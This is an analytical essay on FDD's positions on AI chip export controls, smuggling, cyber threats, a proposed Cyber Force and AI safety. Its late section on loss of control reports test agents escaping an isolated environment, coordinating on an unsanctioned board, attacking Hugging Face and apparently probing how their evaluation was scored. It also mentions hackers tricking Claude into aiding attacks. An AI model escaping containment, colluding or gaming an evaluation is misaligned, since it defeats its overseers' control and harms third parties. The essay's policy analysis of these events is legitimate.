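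FDD's authors were most clearly right about leverage. Supporters of chip sales argue that Chinese dependence on American hardware would give Washington leverage over Beijing. FDD's authors answered that Beijing would "pocket any export control relaxation" and keep working towards self-reliance. Nine days later, Chinese regulators advised companies against buying Nvidia chips. In November, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, as Burnham and Duncan Lazarow reported in FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). Supporters of sales can still reply that if Beijing rejects the chips, offering them does less harm than FDD fears.

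### What would count as failure

The two remaining criticisms are that China has built advanced models despite the controls and that it evades them. FDD's authors respond to the evasion criticism that a black market "proves that export controls bite, not that they fail". Singleton and Fedasiuk made the same argument in April 2026.

They have a point that smuggling shows the controls have some effect, since nobody pays a smuggler's markup for something they can order openly. But it doesn't show how large the effect is, because smuggling would exist whether the controls kept out 90 percent of the chips China wanted or 10 percent. And if less smuggling means that enforcement is working and more smuggling means that the controls are restricting supply, then no amount of smuggling could count against the policy.

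The 2025 paper does make one claim that evidence could refute. Its authors wrote that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, and that a black market can't provide the steady supply of matching hardware that training requires. Later cases make that hard to maintain:

- In March 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment over the smuggling of more than $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-equipped servers to China. At the $35,000 that FDD Action gives as the price of a Blackwell B200, that sum would buy about 70,000 chips, though part of it paid for the rest of the servers.
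- Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips after starting with almost no money, and had Alibaba as its anchor customer. Suppliers didn't need a licence because on paper it was Singaporean, according to McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Investigators are still establishing how many chips reached China.
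- Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells. That November, Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) went further, reporting that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Blackwells, possibly in data centres outside China. It didn't describe the signs.

An indictment doesn't prove guilt, and the reports about training are hard to check. But the amounts are substantial. For comparison, FDD Action estimates that Anthropic's whole Mythos project used tens of thousands of chips, perhaps as many as 100,000.

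FDD's account of DeepSeek also changed. In September 2025, FDD said that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on chips from before the controls or on computers rented abroad. By April 2026, FDD Action was citing the smuggled Blackwells. The two statements are about different models, so both could be true. But the earlier one omits an important source, chips that the first controls allowed. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 names one of these, the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls and Washington didn't restrict until October 2023. DeepSeek's success with the H800 had more to do with how officials drew up the first rules than with chips from before the controls.

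FDD's assessment of the controls changed within a month. In September 2025, the three authors wrote that "existing export controls are working" and counted China's lag as a success for the controls. In October, Burnham treated DeepSeek's progress as proof that they were too weak and as a reason for more. These views are compatible, since a policy can do some good and still need strengthening. But if both China's lag and its progress count in favor of controls, nothing China does could be an argument for fewer of them.

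*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) gave a more useful version of the same view because it identified which control worked and which was missing. It argued that controls had slowed China's chipmaking, but that older machines were letting Beijing narrow the hardware gap.

Burnham's later work also casts doubt on FDD's September verdict that the controls were working. In FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), he wrote that the department had left a gap in May 2025, four months before that verdict, when it stopped enforcing the rule on which FDD had just filed its comment. Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms may have bought high-end American chips without a licence for more than a year.

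### Measuring the delay

FDD says delay is enough but has not said how much delay would justify the controls. One measure is how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Alvin Wang Graylin, of Stanford and the Asia Society, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former intelligence official, argue against controls, saying this gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions on chips and lithography. They think the restrictions may have sped up the narrowing by forcing China to develop cheaper, more self-sufficient technologies and then give them away. They also point out that no export list covers the areas where China leads, such as batteries, robots and rare earth refining.

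The UK AI Security Institute's estimates support Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that the gap has narrowed, at least for cyber tasks. But that doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have closed faster without them. Chinese developers also used smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so the gap narrowed partly because officials failed to enforce the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a stronger point about the drawbacks of controls. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. The department later reversed the order, but foreign customers had seen that Washington could cut them off overnight. The order covered models, while FDD's 2025 paper defended controls on chips, so the episode doesn't refute the paper. It does weaken the claim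 that controls only steer American AI away from dangerous users.

Evidence from Chinese companies is more favourable to FDD. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access to advanced chips their main constraint, as David Feith told Congress in June 2026. After R1's release, DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service for developers, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. But media reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be idle, perhaps partly because state-owned firms had often run their data centres badly. If so, the best private laboratories could be short of chips while many sat unused elsewhere in the country. According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality but might have made it harder to serve models at scale.

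Computing power is another measure of delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Rhodium modelled two policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it would crack down on smuggling and remote access and roll back licensed sales.

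| US policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are only scenarios, but they suggest that enforcement matters a great deal in the short run. By 2030, China's own chip production matters more. If that production grows fast, the United States has only a fivefold lead in compute even with strict enforcement, the same lead it has under the transactional policy if Chinese production grows slowly. That supports FDD's focus on lithography. But so far a large lead in compute has come with a lead of only months in models, so it isn't possible to tell from the compute ratio alone how much time the controls gain.

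The black-market price of chips would be another good test of whether the controls work. If Chinese buyers pay far more than American ones, the controls are restricting supply. If the premium is small, smugglers are meeting most of the demand, and FDD's argument from smuggling fails.

### Selling the chips

While FDD argued for tighter controls, the Trump administration agreed in August 2025 to license Nvidia and AMD to sell certain AI chips to China. On December 8, Trump said he would also allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. Burnham called both decisions a "pay-to-play" scheme. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue from H200 sales, which it arranged to collect as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

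In FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), Burnham argued that the H200 was far better than any Chinese chip and six times as powerful as the other American chips allowed for sale in China. He expected Beijing to use it to ease the chip shortage at firms with military ties until Chinese chips were good enough, and then to stop buying. He also warned that the Chinese military might use the chips itself. He had no evidence that it had received any licensed chips, but the New York Times had reported in June that procurement documents showed the military seeking Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

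When Burnham wrote that brief in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had just told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" of chips to China. Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That is nearly the value of the servers in the March smuggling indictment. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

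Beijing then blocked many of the imports FDD had opposed. It withheld permission for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. By FDD Action's count, Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascends in all of 2025, so the stranded chips would have greatly increased China's compute. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that a country that put the race to build the best models above everything else would not refuse better chips. FDD can answer that Beijing is accepting a short-term loss to build up its own suppliers, as FDD's writers had predicted.

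On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before amid the Megaspeed scandal. Kress said demand for newer chips would protect Nvidia's overall revenue, which supports the FDD Action briefers' claim that American chipmakers don't need Chinese customers to pay for research.

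A new BIS rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). Fourteen months before the rule took effect, FDD had named rentals abroad as one of DeepSeek's sources of compute. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, preferred targeted enforcement, arguing that sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese rivals.

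### The MATCH Act and the Cold War precedent

The MATCH Act, the bill FDD Action promoted most strongly in April, would ban the servicing of DUV machines in China and tighten the rules on new sales. It would claim American jurisdiction over Dutch machines because they contain American technology. Burnham also urged Washington that month to raise the possibility of imposing such limits on its own if the Netherlands and Japan didn't close the gaps in their rules.

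The bill had not become law by December 5, 2026. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), it would give allies 150 days to match American controls, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill before the holiday recess. McGuire expected Congress to pass both it and the AI OVERWATCH Act by the end of the year. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on selling Blackwells to China into law for at least 18 months. FDD Action had backed that bill too, along with others that would raise penalties, extend the time limit for prosecuting violations and give BIS more technical staff.

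Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the U.S. chip export control bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

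Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, had warned of this kind of dispute. They studied CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and drew three lessons. The list of banned goods kept growing because almost any advanced technology has some military use, and the longer list was harder to enforce. The Soviets still obtained much of what they wanted through smuggling, spying and purchases in other countries. When Washington tried to impose its rules on allied companies, it caused political crises in its alliances. Lind and Mastanduno think these problems will be worse with China, which trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did and is much better at putting foreign technology to use.

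The recent record fits their first lesson well. American controls have spread from EUV machines to AI chips, then to rented computing power and briefly to models, and the MATCH Act would extend them to repairs. Their evidence on whether CoCom worked is more mixed. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but the CIA soon found that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected. FDD would consider even a two-year lead in AI a great success.

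Lithography is also a better choke point than most of what CoCom tried to control, since ASML has almost no competitors. But that makes the policy unusually dependent on one foreign government. If the Dutch government refuses to cooperate, the United States would have to threaten a company whose machines American chipmakers also need.

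## AI in cyber operations, the Pentagon and AI safety

FDD's cyber team, CCTI, writes mostly about how hostile states and criminals already use AI. In June 2025, FDD held a panel with Mark Montgomery, Matt Pottinger and Leah Siskind on adversaries' use of AI in military, cyber and influence operations. Siskind's research covers Iran, Russia and North Korea as well as China.

### Cheaper attacks and new ones

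In *AI Is a Gift to Cyber Scammers and Nation-State Hackers* (2025), an FDD brief for the Christmas shopping season, Annie Fixler and CCTI intern Branson Chi described how AI helps attackers. Criminals use it to clone a relative's voice and ask for emergency money, and to write more believable emails and advertisements. States use it to automate hacking. Fixler and Chi cited Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese hackers had tricked its model Claude into helping them attack major American companies and critical infrastructure, and a Ukrainian warning that Russia was using AI to direct some of its cyberattacks.

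Fixler and Chi's figures don't show how much of the damage is due to AI. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before, but that total includes crimes committed without AI. Impostors were phoning worried relatives long before voice cloning made the trick easier and more convincing. Fixler and Chi propose remedies that suit an old crime that has grown. They want public warnings on the social media sites where people see fraudulent ads, and more money for investigators at the FBI and the Secret Service.

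Other writers that month also thought AI had mainly changed the scale of attacks. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that AI had made existing hackers faster and cheaper but had not created new ones. Just Security called the Chinese operation a major escalation because of its speed and volume. According to *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), CSET's Andrew Lohn thought scale could itself defeat defence in depth, a basic method of protection that puts several barriers between an intruder and anything valuable. Each barrier slows the intruder and gives the defender another chance to notice. Barriers do much less to slow an attacker who can try many routes at once and adapt along the way.

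Most of the evidence that AI makes new attacks possible dates from 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited access to selected companies. The model found thousands of serious software flaws on its own, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. Some were previously unknown flaws in code that had been in use for decades. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos finished a 32-step simulated attack in about 30 percent of attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

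A skilled human team could carry out an attack like the simulated one, so these scores mostly show that such attacks are becoming cheaper. The old flaws are better evidence of a new ability, because human reviewers had years to find them and didn't. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, but *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reported significant advances in writing exploits too. It also noted that earlier models had shown sophisticated skills throughout 2025, so Mythos continued a trend. Fixler and Chi's warning about automation has held up well and, if anything, was understated.

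### More flaws than anyone can fix

CCTI has published little about Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Siskind and Nidhi Ummettala, another CCTI intern, wrote about its consequences for defenders in FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026). In the first month of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave companies access to the model, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Organisations must verify each flaw, tell whoever maintains the software and then install a fix. These steps now take longer than finding the flaw, so Siskind and Ummettala expect federal agencies to repair the worst flaws first and leave others open.

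Siskind and Ummettala wrote a week after the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a scheme for deciding which flaws to fix first. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments run it with AI developers, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Siskind and Ummettala want Congress to protect companies from lawsuits when they share information with Gold Eagle, as it did for other cyber threats in 2015. They also want the government to bring in private-sector experts to assess the flaws.

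The proposed legal protection could lead a company to report a flaw mainly to avoid blame for having ignored it. Congress could limit that risk by protecting the act of sharing and leaving companies liable for negligence. Siskind and Ummettala acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for any hostile intelligence service, and they recommend strict access controls and constant monitoring. Deleting the details of each flaw once it is fixed would also help.

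Defenders have little time. An article in War on the Rocks argued that AI would widen the attackers' advantage for now, since an attacker needs only one working exploit. Anthropic had estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. That estimate now looks slightly optimistic, because the House committees cited a finding that a Chinese model could build exploits about as well as Mythos only five months later. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that most assessments expected China to have similar models within a year, if it didn't have them already.

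Georgianna Shea, CCTI's chief technologist, also argued in *From Static Inventory to Real-Time Defense* (2026) that organisations must respond far faster than their current procedures allow. Her subject was the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, an organisation with an accurate list can quickly find which of its systems use that component. The advice is sensible, but she published it on the website of Cybeats, a software security vendor that lists her as an adviser.

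Experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) thought that familiar security measures and policy choices could largely control the risks. FDD's recommendations fit that view, since almost all concern better patching, staffing and information sharing.

Restricting the models themselves is more controversial. When Washington blocked Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, security leaders at companies including Adobe and Zoom objected that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to OODA Loop's *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic’s banned model*. Siskind and Ummettala mentioned the order only as a sign that the White House was paying attention to cyber risks. The objection is serious for FDD, which had asked in May 2025 for tighter controls on the weights of closed American models. Companies in allied countries are among the defenders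 who need such models.

### What FDD wants from the Pentagon

FDD's most detailed military proposal is for a new armed service, the Cyber Force, to recruit, train and equip cyber operators. Each of the armed services currently trains its own operators and supplies them to Cyber Command, which directs operations. Lonergan and Montgomery (2025) argued in *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* that this arrangement fails because no service treats cyber as its main job. For an earlier study, they had interviewed more than 75 serving and retired officers with cyber experience. Under their proposal, Cyber Command would continue to direct the operators, and promotion would depend more on expertise than on years served.

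AI has only a small place in that plan. Lonergan and Montgomery wrote that the new force "must not be the 'AI service'". It could develop AI for its own missions, but they did not want it to become responsible for every technology connected with computers. They did not say who should develop AI for the rest of the military.

By June 2026, AI had become one of the main arguments for the force. A commission run by CCTI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies published a plan to create it. MeriTalk reported that the force would develop ideas for autonomous cyber operations and for teams of people and machines. At the launch, recorded in FDD's *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), the commission's co-chair Edward Cardon, a retired general who isn't on FDD's staff, cited Mythos and the Chinese operation against Claude. He argued that a force facing such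 rapid change may have to build its own tools instead of waiting for the Army to supply them.

Montgomery added that China has about ten times as many offensive cyber operators as the United States "by most estimates", though he named none, and that AI tools will make each of them more effective. But if AI takes over much of an operator's work, the number of operators matters less and the quality of the models, where the United States leads, matters more. Montgomery's case is stronger on skill than on numbers, and he said the American force is short of masters, its most highly trained operators.

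The commission's staffing plan doesn't quite match FDD's earlier advice. Lonergan and Montgomery wanted a higher share of civilians than other services have, and noted that civilians already made up about 20 percent of Cyber Command's main operational force. Montgomery told reporters he could imagine a force that was half civilian. But the commission based its budget on 20,000 active-duty personnel, 5,000 members of the National Guard and 5,000 civilians. Civilians would make up only about 17 percent of the total, which is low for a force meant to attract AI engineers who don't want military careers.

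The commission assumed that a president had already ordered the new service, so its report is not evidence that the country needs one. Montgomery says the strongest opponents are former commanders and deputy commanders of Cyber Command, who he thinks hear the proposal as criticism of their own work. Their experience still deserves some weight, and the Pentagon has its own plan, Cyber Command 2.0, to improve recruitment and training without a new service. Lonergan and Montgomery reply that Cyber Command can set standards for the services but can do little when a service fails to meet them.

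The Pentagon plans to spend far more on AI than the Cyber Force would cost. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reported that it requested $58.5 billion for AI and for connecting its command systems in fiscal year 2027. Of that, $46 billion would go towards an "AI Arsenal" and the deployment of frontier models through GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The commission put the initial cost of a Cyber Force at $10 billion to $11 billion, most of it already in the budget. Sutton (2026), testifying for the Pentagon, described AI as a force multiplier in cyberspace. AI helps less if the force has too few experts, which is the best argument for taking FDD's staffing proposals seriously alongside the Pentagon's spending.

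FDD has written less about what the Pentagon should buy. In *The Pentagon must balance speed with safety as it modernizes software*, Shea (2025) argued that the department should know what is in its software before it speeds up purchases. She proposed using an existing government repository of suppliers' security records, which would need no new infrastructure. As of mid-October 2026, FDD's *Anthropic* page, which collects its articles about the company, listed nothing on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

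FDD's account of the PLA's use of AI is still based mostly on Chinese doctrine and plans. In a December 2025 FDD brief on the Pentagon's annual report about the PLA, Jack Burnham described "an ever-more sophisticated Chinese military". The operation involving Claude is more direct evidence of how Chinese hackers use AI. They used an American model, so denying China chips would not have prevented the operation, but better checks on who uses American models might have.

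### What FDD means by AI safety

FDD rarely uses the term "AI safety". Most of its work on dangerous models concerns what people do with them or what their makers build into them, such as DeepSeek's vulnerability to malicious requests and the insecure code CrowdStrike found. Ryan Brobst's September 2026 article on terrorism, listed on the *Anthropic* page, takes a similar approach. Brobst finds it understandable that AI-designed plagues and nuclear bombs have attracted the most attention, but argues that terrorists have easier ways to use AI.

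Researchers in AI safety also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Siskind's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), published in the American foreign policy magazine The National Interest, is about this risk. It was the only article listed on FDD's *AI safety* page in August 2026.

She was responding to an incident in July. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*.

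Siskind objected to treating the escape as something that had merely happened to OpenAI. People at the company had relaxed the models' safety limits for the test, designed the closed environment and supplied a tool that could reach the internet. "AI models are not forces of nature", she wrote. She wants stronger federal oversight.

Siskind is right that OpenAI was responsible. California made a similar argument when it sued the company in November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But responsibility is different from control. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's staff could have isolated the agents better, but that would not have explained why the agents tried to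 get out or shown how to train agents that wouldn't. Researchers who worry about loss of control are mainly concerned with those two problems, which Siskind's argument doesn't address.

Two details of her account also need correcting. She wrote that the agents broke in to steal an answer key, but METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. She wrote that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal". But two weeks earlier, Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) had quoted Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligent AI, saying that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit".

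FDD's support for testing models before release is mostly indirect. Burnham has asked for more staff and money for CAISI's parent agency, but mainly so that it can assess Chinese models. After Mythos, the Trump administration considered mandatory checks on American models, like the approval process for new medicines. It later ordered agencies to draw up a framework for reviewing models before release. In August, the White House said the framework was complete but had not published it, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

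Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired, warned that moving evaluations from civilian bodies to national security agencies could blur the line between regulator and customer. OpenAI has an interest in who regulates it, but his concern is reasonable, because a department spending billions on frontier models will not want to find reasons to delay them. Burnham's request would at least strengthen a civilian agency.

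### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Siskind also criticised Anthropic, which warned in June 2026 that its models were close to improving themselves without human involvement and that the world needed a temporary pause in AI development. She compared AI executives to Chicken Little, except that they also make the acorns that fall from the sky. The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, but a company can consistently support a pause that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone, just as a country can support disarmament treaties without disarming first.

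FDD's analysts have said little directly about how a pause would affect competition with China, but their other work implies that China would catch up. In January 2025, Pottinger and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "proactive development efforts and strong export controls" to preserve America's advantage. If Chinese models trail by six to eight months, as CAISI and Epoch AI estimates suggest, a six-month American pause could use up most of the lead.

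That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing at the same speed. Some of their progress comes from distilling American models, so they would have less to copy if American companies stopped releasing better ones. They also say they lack chips. A pause would give them time to catch up with existing American models, but overtaking them would require more of their own research and computing power. FDD's case for export controls depends on overtaking being difficult.

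Kyle Chan gives a different reply in his testimony for Brookings. If Chinese policymakers care more about factories, robots and cheap models than about reaching AGI, then China is not in the race that the United States would supposedly lose by pausing. American companies could also keep selling and improving uses of their existing models while they paused work on more powerful ones. But Chinese laboratories could produce a dangerous hacking model without aiming for AGI, and they have been closing the gap in cyber skills quickly. Chan's reply is therefore more convincing about general economic competition than about cyber operations.

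A pause that included China would avoid much of the problem, though each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Beijing has shown some interest in restricting its own models. In July 2026, after Reuters reported that China was considering export controls on its AI models, Burnham wrote that the country was "increasingly concerned over what its AI investments have wrought". Such controls would keep Chinese models in China without slowing their development, so Beijing's interest in them is weak evidence that it would accept a pause.

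Testing models before release would take much less time. Even a month of testing for each new American model would use only a small part of a six-to-eight-month lead, and developers could continue their research in the meantime.
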